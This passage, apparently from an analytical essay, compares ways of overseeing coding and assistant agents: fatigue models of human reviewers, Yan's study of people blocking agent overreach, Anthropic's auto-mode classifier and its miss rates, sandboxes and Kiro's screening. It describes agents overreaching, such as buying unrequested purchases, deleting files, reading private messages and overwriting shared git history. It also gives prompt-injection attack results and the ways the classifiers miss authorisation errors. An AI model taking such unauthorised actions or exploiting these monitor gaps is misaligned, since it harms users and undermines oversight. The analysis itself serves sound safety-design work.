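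Turan applied this formula to 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing a person's approval and 31 as actions to block, and counted the last two groups as dangerous. Fixed rules and a language model gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions below a threshold ran without a prompt, and the simulated reviewer judged the rest. A lower threshold lets fewer dangerous actions skip review but tires the reviewer sooner.

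| Capacity C | Best share of actions to review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through when everything is reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

With C = 25, a reviewer who sees everything stops about 36 of the 83 dangerous actions, while one who sees 64% of the list stops about 48. Turan reached nearly the opposite conclusion for a reviewer who never tires. When letting through an action that should be blocked was counted as 50 times as bad as a needless prompt, the best policy was to ask about almost everything.

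### Why the choice of prompts matters more than the number

Reviewing everything does worse in this model because safe prompts use up reliability that the reviewer needs for later, dangerous ones. It does not follow that removing prompts helps in itself. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous and spread evenly through the session, and the reviewer has a capacity of 25:

| What the reviewer sees | Prompts | Dangerous actions among them | Dangerous actions stopped |
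|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 100 | 10 | 5.6 |
| Actions chosen by a good filter | 40 | 9 | 8.5 |
| Actions chosen at random | 40 | 4 | 3.8 |

The reviewer is equally fresh in the last two cases. Random selection still does worst, because six dangerous actions run without review. Even a very tired reviewer stops one dangerous action in five, so an extra prompt at the end of the session can only help. Safe prompts do harm when they tire the reviewer before dangerous ones arrive. In this example, the filter is worth using if at least six of the ten dangerous actions are among the 40 it selects.

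Such a filter is hard to build when the actions are ambiguous. On Turan's list, any risk-score threshold low enough to catch every dangerous action also flagged nearly all the safe ones. Turan also had a language model label the actions as a cautious, a pragmatic and a strictly compliant reviewer. The pragmatic reviewer labeled 87 of the 125 actions safe, and the cautious one labeled 45 safe. Agreement among the three was 0.52, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People might agree more or less than these simulated reviewers, but a team that wants to remove only the prompts for safe actions must first decide what it considers safe.

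Too few checks can also waste time. Zhou and colleagues first watched eight people use agents. Seven disliked having to wait until the end to confirm the result, but one of the eight would rather have done the whole task without an agent than check each of the agent's steps. Their schedule of intermediate checks minimises the time people spend confirming and redoing work, so it doesn't show which schedule would stop the most dangerous actions.

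### An assumed curve

Turan states that the fatigue curve is an assumption and that nobody has fitted it to real reviewers. The assumption that a fresh reviewer is perfect matters most, because it determines how much a filter can help by reducing fatigue. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If the reviewer in the example above caught 17% in the first 50 prompts and 5% afterwards, they would stop 1.1 of the ten dangerous actions when shown every action, and 1.5 with the filter. The filter would then stop less than half an extra action on average, compared with nearly three if a fresh reviewer were perfect.

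Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026), who trained a system in *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* to decide whether a person or an AI should classify each image in a series. In their three example curves, a simulated expert's accuracy starts at 80% or 90%, peaks at between 90% and 100% as the expert warms up, and declines towards a floor of between 50% and 70% as the expert tires. Turan's floor is 20%, and although it is a catch rate rather than accuracy on images, the contrast shows how much the result depends on the numbers chosen. Zhang and colleagues took the general shape of their curves from psychological research, but their experts, like Turan's reviewer, are simulated.

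Players in Wauters's browser game improved over their first few commands. If reviewers warm up the same way, this would slightly weaken the case for fewer prompts, since a reviewer who answers only a handful might never reach their best.

Both models leave out the effect of rarity, which could make a filter more useful than they predict. In the example, the filter raises the share of dangerous actions among the prompts from 10% to 22.5%. If people review commands the way they search images, they should then miss a smaller share of the dangerous actions they are shown. A filter that itself blocked the most dangerous actions could have the opposite effect, because the reviewer would rarely see one.

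### Three ways to supervise the same day

Yan's experiment in August 2026 allows a comparison with real people. The 113 participants lived in the United States and worked outside the software industry. In sessions of about 11 minutes, they supervised an agent through a simulated day of sorting email, getting to the airport and finishing travel plans. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for these tasks, such as booking a $35 ride. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, permanently deleting an old timesheet or reading private messages. The agent had no access to real accounts or money.

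One group allowed or denied every action, and another set rules in advance. In the remaining group, automated screening let some actions run and sent the others to the participant. Yan had generated the screening decisions with a language model before the study, and they were the same for everyone in that group.

| Design | People | Average prompts | Overreach blocked | Average time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
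| Approval of every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated screening | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| Rules set in advance | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s |

People let nearly all the necessary actions through under every design, so the differences are mainly in how much overreach they stopped.

The first two groups provide the cleaner test of whether fewer prompts help. Screening was close to ideal, since it removed eight prompts, all for necessary actions, and kept the prompts for all seven cases of overreach. Participants in the screened group also knew that the assistant would ask only when it was unsure, so each prompt was a hint that something might be wrong. They spent an average of 12 seconds on each prompt, compared with 8 seconds in the group that saw every prompt, but this may be only because the eight removed prompts were quick to answer.

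Despite these advantages, the people with screening blocked slightly less overreach. The gap of 6 percentage points could easily be chance, since the margins of error in Yan's other comparisons were 11 to 12 points either way. With a similar margin here, a small benefit from screening is still possible, but a large one is unlikely.

### Why rules blocked the least

Participants in the third group set one rule for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They could choose to allow such actions automatically, be asked each time, or never allow them. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow". Sixteen of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four.

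An "ask" rule postpones the decision until the prompt appears. The 35 participants who had rules faced 245 cases of overreach in total. "Never" rules blocked 31, "allow" rules let 15 run, and "ask" rules turned the other 199 into prompts. People approved 133 of those prompts, or 66.8%. The groups without rules approved 40.3% of the same kinds of requests when they saw every action and 46.1% when they had automated screening.

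These approvals explain the poor result. If people with rules had approved each type of overreach as often as those who saw every action, they would have blocked about 61% of overreach overall, almost the same share as the group without rules or screening. The few "allow" rules had little effect by comparison.

Broad categories gave people a good reason to choose "ask". A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the ride to the airport, while an "allow" rule would have let the agent buy the lounge pass. This doesn't fully explain the choice, because 23 of 35 people also chose "ask" for private information, where a "never" rule would not have blocked any of the agent's tasks. They could not have known in advance that the agent wouldn't need this information, so keeping the option open was reasonable.

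Some people also avoided a firm rule when they seemed to have a firm view. Before the simulated day, everyone answered two example questions about each category. In 22 cases, people in the rules group answered "allow" to both or "never" to both, but they set the matching rule in only 11 of these. Some views also softened later. In 56 cases, people had answered "never" to a matching example but then set an "ask" rule, and in 24 of these they approved the action when the prompt appeared.

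Yan's data can't show why people with rules approved more. They may have felt their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, so whatever still reached them seemed acceptable. They may also have found an offer of travel insurance more tempting during a trip than in a general question beforehand. People felt equally in control under all three designs, so their sense of control didn't indicate that the rules were protecting them less.

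### What could have distorted the comparison

People who chose "never" did not see prompts for those actions, so the 66.8% approval rate comes from participants who were more open to such requests. This exaggerates the difference from the other groups. The selection does not affect the 39.6% blocking rate, which includes every participant and all seven actions, whether a person or a rule made the decision. After statistical adjustment, the blocking rate was 20.1 percentage points lower for people with rules than for those who approved every action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1 points).

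Recruitment is a more serious concern. Yan assigned participants to the designs at random, then recruited more people only for the rules group because it was smaller than the others. Among the 94 people originally assigned at random, the rules group differed from the group that approved every action by 25.0 points, so the later recruits did not create the result. But only 16 of those 94 people were in the rules group.

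If participants were equally likely to be assigned each design, a group this small would occur by chance only about once in 100 studies, even if all six people whom Yan excluded from the first 100 had belonged to it. Assignment may have been uneven, or more people may have quit when they had to write rules. Quitting would make the design look worse than it is if careful people were more likely to quit, and better if impatient people were.

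Rules blocked 14.5 points less than automated screening, but this difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

An action can also be overreach without being dangerous. One of the seven actions was a call to the airport to confirm the flight, which many users would welcome, and 88% of the people who saw every action allowed it. Without that call, people approved about 32% of prompted overreach when they saw every action, 40% with screening and 61% with rules, so the order stays the same. Some participants may also have approved a lounge pass because the money was imaginary.

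### Why the expectation survives

Yan's session was too short to test whether tired people recover when they get fewer prompts. With a capacity of 25, Turan's reviewer would still be perfect after Yan's 18 prompts, so cutting eight of them would make no difference. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, had already seen at least 50 prompts when they reached the late ones. A developer who answers 200 prompts a day could benefit from a reduction that did nothing for Yan's participants. Overreach also made up 39% of the agent's actions in Yan's experiment, so participants did not get the long runs of harmless prompts that a developer sees.

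Yan's results contradict the stronger claim that any design with fewer prompts will lead to better decisions. Screening and rules produced almost the same number of prompts, yet people with rules approved much more of the overreach they saw. How a design selects prompts, and what people think the selection means, may matter as much as the number of prompts. The experiment can't separate these influences because Yan compared complete designs, which differed in several ways at once.

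A better test would randomly assign developers to see the same few dangerous commands among either 20 or 200 prompts. The researchers would choose which harmless prompts to remove and count how many dangerous and safe commands each group blocked. If tiredness or habituation matters, the group with 20 prompts should block more dangerous commands without blocking a larger share of the safe ones.

### Making rules that settle a decision

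Developers may use rules differently from Yan's participants. Nearly half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had created an allow rule for shell commands, often a very broad one. The tool asks by default, and developers usually add these rules to stop the prompts. Wang, Li and Tian (2026) point out in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* that "always allow" settings reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent can do. A broad "allow" rule removes prompts that give the developer a chance to notice a problem, while an "ask" rule keeps both the prompt and the decision.

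A firm rule also depends on correctly identifying the actions it covers. Yan separately built a program in which a language model sorts an agent's tools by their likely consequences, using their names, descriptions and the inputs they accept. In a simulation of "never" rules, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that a rule should have blocked, and stopped 4% of those it should have left alone. Sending uncertain cases to the user reduced the share of missed tools to 11%, but raised the share of tools wrongly interrupted to 7%, mostly through needless prompts. The experiment with people used categories that Yan had checked beforehand, so these errors did not affect it.

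Researchers have proposed ways to reduce the work of writing rules. Of the 21 permission systems that Michael and Roesner reviewed, six let users describe rules in ordinary language. Five others predict suitable permissions from the task and its context, without asking the user to specify them, and one predicts them from the user's earlier decisions. Commercial agents gave users more direct control but asked for approval more often. In ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode, Michael and Roesner had to approve every action that a permission setting covered, and found no way to approve actions in advance.

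Yan suggests combining rules with what the agent learns from the user's answers. If a user keeps approving messages to the same person, the agent could propose a rule for that recipient and continue to ask about new ones. Such a rule would be narrower than "allow sending" and would produce fewer prompts than "ask". But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue rather than a stable preference. A tool that learned from a tired developer's answers could turn careless approvals into lasting permissions. Yan's proposal offers some protection by requiring the user to confirm each new rule. However, the confirmation is another prompt, and a careless answer to it would affect every later action that the rule covers.

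## Automated review and sandboxes in place of prompts

A standing rule is set before anyone knows the details of the actions it covers. In auto mode, a second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, evaluates each risky action just before it runs. Unlike a person, the classifier doesn't tire or form habits, but it can misjudge an action or lack the facts it needs.

### How auto mode sorts actions

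According to Anthropic's March account, most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code automatically allows file reads, searches and other tools that can't change anything, as well as actions the user has allowed with narrow rules. It also allows edits to files inside the project, because the user can review them through version control. The classifier checks the rest, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

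Broad allow rules would let the most dangerous commands skip this check, so Claude Code suspends rules such as `Bash(python:*)` while auto mode is on and restores them when the user switches to another mode.

The classifier first answers yes or no on whether to block the action, without reasoning and under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. Otherwise, the classifier receives the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and the second answer decides.

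That material is the user's messages and the agent's actions, close to what the better approval screens showed in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues. Anthropic leaves out the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also leaves out the results of earlier actions, since these may include a web page or file containing an attacker's instructions. When Anthropic included both, the classifier did worse on cases of overreach. When Anthropic included only the actions, the classifier missed fewer dangers but blocked things the user had plainly asked for.

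Because of this omission, if an agent tries to cancel a job that the user never identified, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up. By August, Anthropic had begun separately giving the classifier some of the facts it needs to decide. For example, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the classifier now receives a list of what has changed in the project.

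The classifier's instructions also define consent narrowly. A request to "clean up my branches" doesn't authorise deleting a whole batch of them, and "can we fix this?" counts as a question rather than an instruction. Anything the agent chooses on its own is unauthorised until the user approves it.

### Error rates in March 2026

Anthropic tested the quick check alone and then the full process on three sets of actions:

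| | False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | Missed among 52 real cases of overreach | Missed among 1,000 artificial attempts to send out data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The slower check examines only the actions the quick one flagged, so it can release those but can't catch any the quick one missed. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. Adding the slower check lets through about 810 more safe actions and one more dangerous one. The classifier becomes more lenient, but it also gets better at separating dangerous actions from safe ones. The measure of that ability, d′, rises from about 2.9 to 3.6. Both values would probably be lower if all the safe actions had resembled dangerous ones, as `rm -rf dist/` resembles `rm -rf /`.

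The 17% miss rate represents about nine of 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an Anthropic employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes overreach that nobody noticed. The classifier later caught 89% of the commands in the test with paid testers, but those commands were clearly dangerous, whereas overreach can look like sensible problem-solving.

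In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as authorised by the user. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a pull request), and the agent decided to overwrite the shared history of the code. The request was related to the action but did not authorise it. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no fix whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

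### What happens after a block

When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way instead of working around the block. After a false alarm, the agent therefore usually has to retry only once, and the user may never hear of it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. If it is running from a script with nobody to ask, it stops.

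At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 5,000 safe actions would produce 20 false alarms. If false alarms were independent, three safe actions in a row would all be blocked about once in 16 million times. They are not independent, because an agent may retry a harmless action in slightly different words, but three consecutive blocks still suggest that the agent keeps trying something the classifier flags as dangerous. The resulting prompt deserves more attention than a routine one, but the developer may have been doing something else for an hour when it appears.

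The classifier is designed never to approve some actions, such as sending code or passwords to an outside service. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to leave auto mode or run the command themselves.

### From option to default

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as an optional research preview for Team plan customers. In early June, Anthropic made it an option for people using Claude Code through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's cloud services. It became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July.

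On 7 August, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Hall (2026) reported in *PSA* that the change took effect on 14 August. Anthropic also stopped charging these customers for use of the classifier. People who had set a different default kept it, though some received a one-time invitation to switch.

By 28 September, *Claude Code Modes Compared* (Aleinikov, 2026) described auto mode as the default since version 2.1.283. Anthropic's documentation confirms that this version removed the restriction to certain plans for interactive sessions in the terminal and the code editor VS Code. On 22 October, Anthropic said that most Claude apps would follow the next week for new sessions on Pro, Max and Team. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against the software on 12 November, lists the exceptions that still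 start in manual mode: scripted runs, programs built with Anthropic's agent toolkit, and a configuration for US health data.

In March, Anthropic recommended auto mode mainly to people who would otherwise use bypass mode, and wrote that it was "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. Five months later, it became the default for users regardless of how carefully they review actions. Anthropic's test with paid testers supports the change if most users review as those testers did, but it doesn't address the March concern about users who read every prompt.

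### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a production database. It also rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action.

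Unrequested harm rated 7 or higher occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. The gap remained at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many harmless sessions were also flagged. Suppose each setting has 100,000 sessions, 63 of which contain serious unrequested harm. If the safety systems flag 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the shares are 6.3% and 2.4% even though the two settings are equally safe. Auto mode could have more harmless flagged sessions if a session is flagged even when the classifier blocks the attempted action. If the systems instead flag auto mode sessions less often than manual ones, the true difference is larger than it looks. Anthropic has not published the number of sessions in either group, so outsiders can't calculate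 the rate of harm across all sessions or a margin of error.

Users had also chosen their own settings, since auto mode was still optional. Developers working on production systems had good reason to stay with manual approval, and their agents had more opportunity to damage a production database. But people may have chosen auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more chances to do harm in one session.

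Some harmful actions under manual approval may have run without a prompt, because users' broad allow rules stay active in manual mode. The 6.3% could therefore reflect overly broad rules as well as careless approvals. The comparison doesn't suggest that auto mode made real work more dangerous, but it can't establish that auto mode cut serious harm by more than half.

### The dangerous actions that still run

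Willison's objection that auto mode still missed 11% of the dangerous commands matters more as people let their agents take more actions. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, a classifier that misses 11% of those lets one through about every 9,000 actions. At the 17% miss rate from March, it lets one through about every 6,000.

Auto mode also encourages people to delegate more. Anthropic's article *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Kai Zhou, an engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, usually has three or four sessions running at once. The paid testers let through 910 dangerous commands, while auto mode let through 116. A user who had reviewed commands as the testers did could therefore switch to auto mode and let an agent take nearly eight times as many actions before the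 total harm returned to its former level. For a user who used to catch half of the dangerous commands, the limit would be about four and a half times as many actions.

Willison worried more about attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. Trajectory Labs, a firm that Anthropic hired, had tried 72 such attacks ten times each. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models in bypass mode, so the models had resisted nearly all of them without the classifier's help. The results for OpenAI's Codex show the effect of automated review more clearly. Attacks succeeded 19.03% of the time when Codex had full access and 5.83% with its own automatic reviewer, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI has since released a new version of that reviewer.

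Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the payroll company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session can alter production systems.

This advice is sound for developers who actually check what they approve. A session devoted to one production change should produce fewer prompts than a day of ordinary coding, and the developer knows what is at stake. But switching to manual mode also removes the classifier, so it helps only if the developer catches more than the classifier would have. Developers can instead stay in auto mode and write "ask" rules for particular commands, such as those that deploy software. Claude Code follows these rules in every mode, and the classifier continues to check the other commands.

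### Sandboxes

Willison prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A sandbox does this by limiting what a program can reach, whatever command it runs. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes Claude Code's sandbox, which lets the agent change files only inside the project folder and connect only to approved internet addresses. The operating system enforces both limits, so they also apply to any script or program that a command starts.

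Inside the sandbox, shell commands run without prompts. If the agent tries to reach something outside it, the user can decide whether to allow it. If the project is in the home directory, a sandboxed `rm -rf ~` could still destroy it, but not the photographs stored next to it. Nobody has to work out what `python3 setup.py` does before running it, because the sandbox also restricts the script.

A sandbox needs to limit both file access and network access. An agent that can read a password file and use the internet freely could send the password anywhere, and one that can change any file could alter the system to escape its network limits.

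In Anthropic's internal use, the sandbox reduced approval prompts by 84%. Anthropic doesn't report whether people answered the remaining prompts more carefully. Those prompts should at least be easier to judge, since a request to contact a new address shows the address.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* argues that a model-based check can never be fully reliable and so can't be the only protection. Once someone has set a sandbox's limits, it doesn't depend on anyone's judgement of a command. But those limits can be too loose. An ordinary sandbox that lets the agent connect to the team's code server won't stop it from deleting every old branch there. The web version of Claude Code adds a separate check that lets the agent send changes only to the branch it is working on.

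Sandboxes also take effort to maintain. Each new capability needs configuring, and many development tasks need access to the internet or other parts of the computer. According to Anthropic's documentation, if Claude Code's sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default displays a warning and runs commands without it. A user who overlooks the warning may believe the commands are sandboxed when they aren't. Administrators can change this setting so that Claude Code won't run without the sandbox.

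### Kiro asks when it is unsure

Amazon's Kiro, which added "Approve for me" on 10 November 2026, leaves more decisions to the user. The user's rules apply first, and a language model reviews any action they don't cover. Giri and Raina write that Kiro runs actions the model classifies as safe, blocks those it classifies as unsafe, and asks the user about those it can't classify. If three steps in a row include a blocked action, Kiro goes back to asking the user for approval and includes the reason in the prompt.

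During one week of use inside Amazon, rules settled about 70% of actions and the model reviewed the other 30%. It sent about 2% of the reviewed actions to the user and blocked under 1%. The review therefore produced roughly 6 prompts per 1,000 actions, compared with 158 per 1,000 in the earlier sample of Kiro sessions. The reduction is clearly large, although the two samples cover different people and users' own "ask" rules may have added to the 6.

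Giri and Raina give no catch rate or false alarm rate, so these figures show how often Kiro prompts users but not whether it prompts them for the right actions. The feature is off by default, and Kiro charges for the actions it reviews. Kiro also has a separate sandbox, because approving a command doesn't limit what the command can reach.

It makes sense to send uncertain cases to the user, who may have information the model lacks, such as whether `npm.internal` belongs to the company. But these cases may also be the hardest to judge. In Yan's experiment, people who knew that the assistant would prompt them only in uncertain cases blocked only 53.9% of overreach. The prompt Kiro shows after repeated blocks also includes an option to create a permanent allow rule, so a careless answer could affect many later actions.

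### How a filter changes the remaining prompts

A filter can make dangerous actions much more common among the prompts that people see. Let p be the share of all actions that are dangerous, c the filter's catch rate and f its false alarm rate. If the filter sends everything it flags to a person, the dangerous share of the prompts is:

cp / (cp + f(1 − p))

Suppose one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and the filter catches 83% of dangerous actions and wrongly flags 0.4% of safe ones, which are the March figures for auto mode. Among 100,000 actions, it flags 83 of the 100 dangerous ones and about 400 of the 99,900 safe ones. The person answers about 483 prompts, of which about 17% are for dangerous actions. Without the filter, they would answer 100,000 prompts, of which 0.1% are for dangerous actions.

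| Dangerous actions | Prompts per 100,000 actions | Dangerous share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,226 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 483 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 408 | 2% |

When dangerous actions are rare, the share of prompts that are for dangerous actions depends mostly on the false alarm rate. In the main example, the quick check alone would catch 93 of the 100 dangerous actions but also flag almost 8,500 safe ones, so only about 1% of prompts would be for dangerous actions. A sandbox that removed 84% of prompts, all for safe actions, would raise the share from 0.1% to only about 0.6%.

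At 17%, careful reading becomes worthwhile even by Herley's standard. In the earlier example of an accident that takes 10 hours to repair, the time worth spending on each prompt rises from 18 seconds to about 50 minutes. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people spent 33 seconds on the fullest approval screen. At that rate, reading 483 screens would take about four and a half hours, compared with almost 139 hours to answer 100,000 ordinary prompts at five seconds each.

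The same calculation explains why a tool might not ask about everything it flags. If the filter blocks all 483 actions, it stops 83 dangerous ones. Human review can't raise that number, because a reviewer can only release actions. A reviewer who catches 66% of the dangerous actions they see, the average in Wauters's game, would let many of the 400 safe actions proceed but stop only 55 of the dangerous ones. Claude Code avoids this loss by returning the block to the agent, which can often find another way to finish the task. Kiro can avoid much of it by blocking the clearest dangers and asking only about the doubtful ones.

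The flagged safe actions would also be harder to recognise as safe than ordinary ones, because something about them looked dangerous to the filter. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included a block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false alarm rate of 0.4%, about 10% of sessions would include a block even if the classifier reviewed only safe actions, at about 26 per session.
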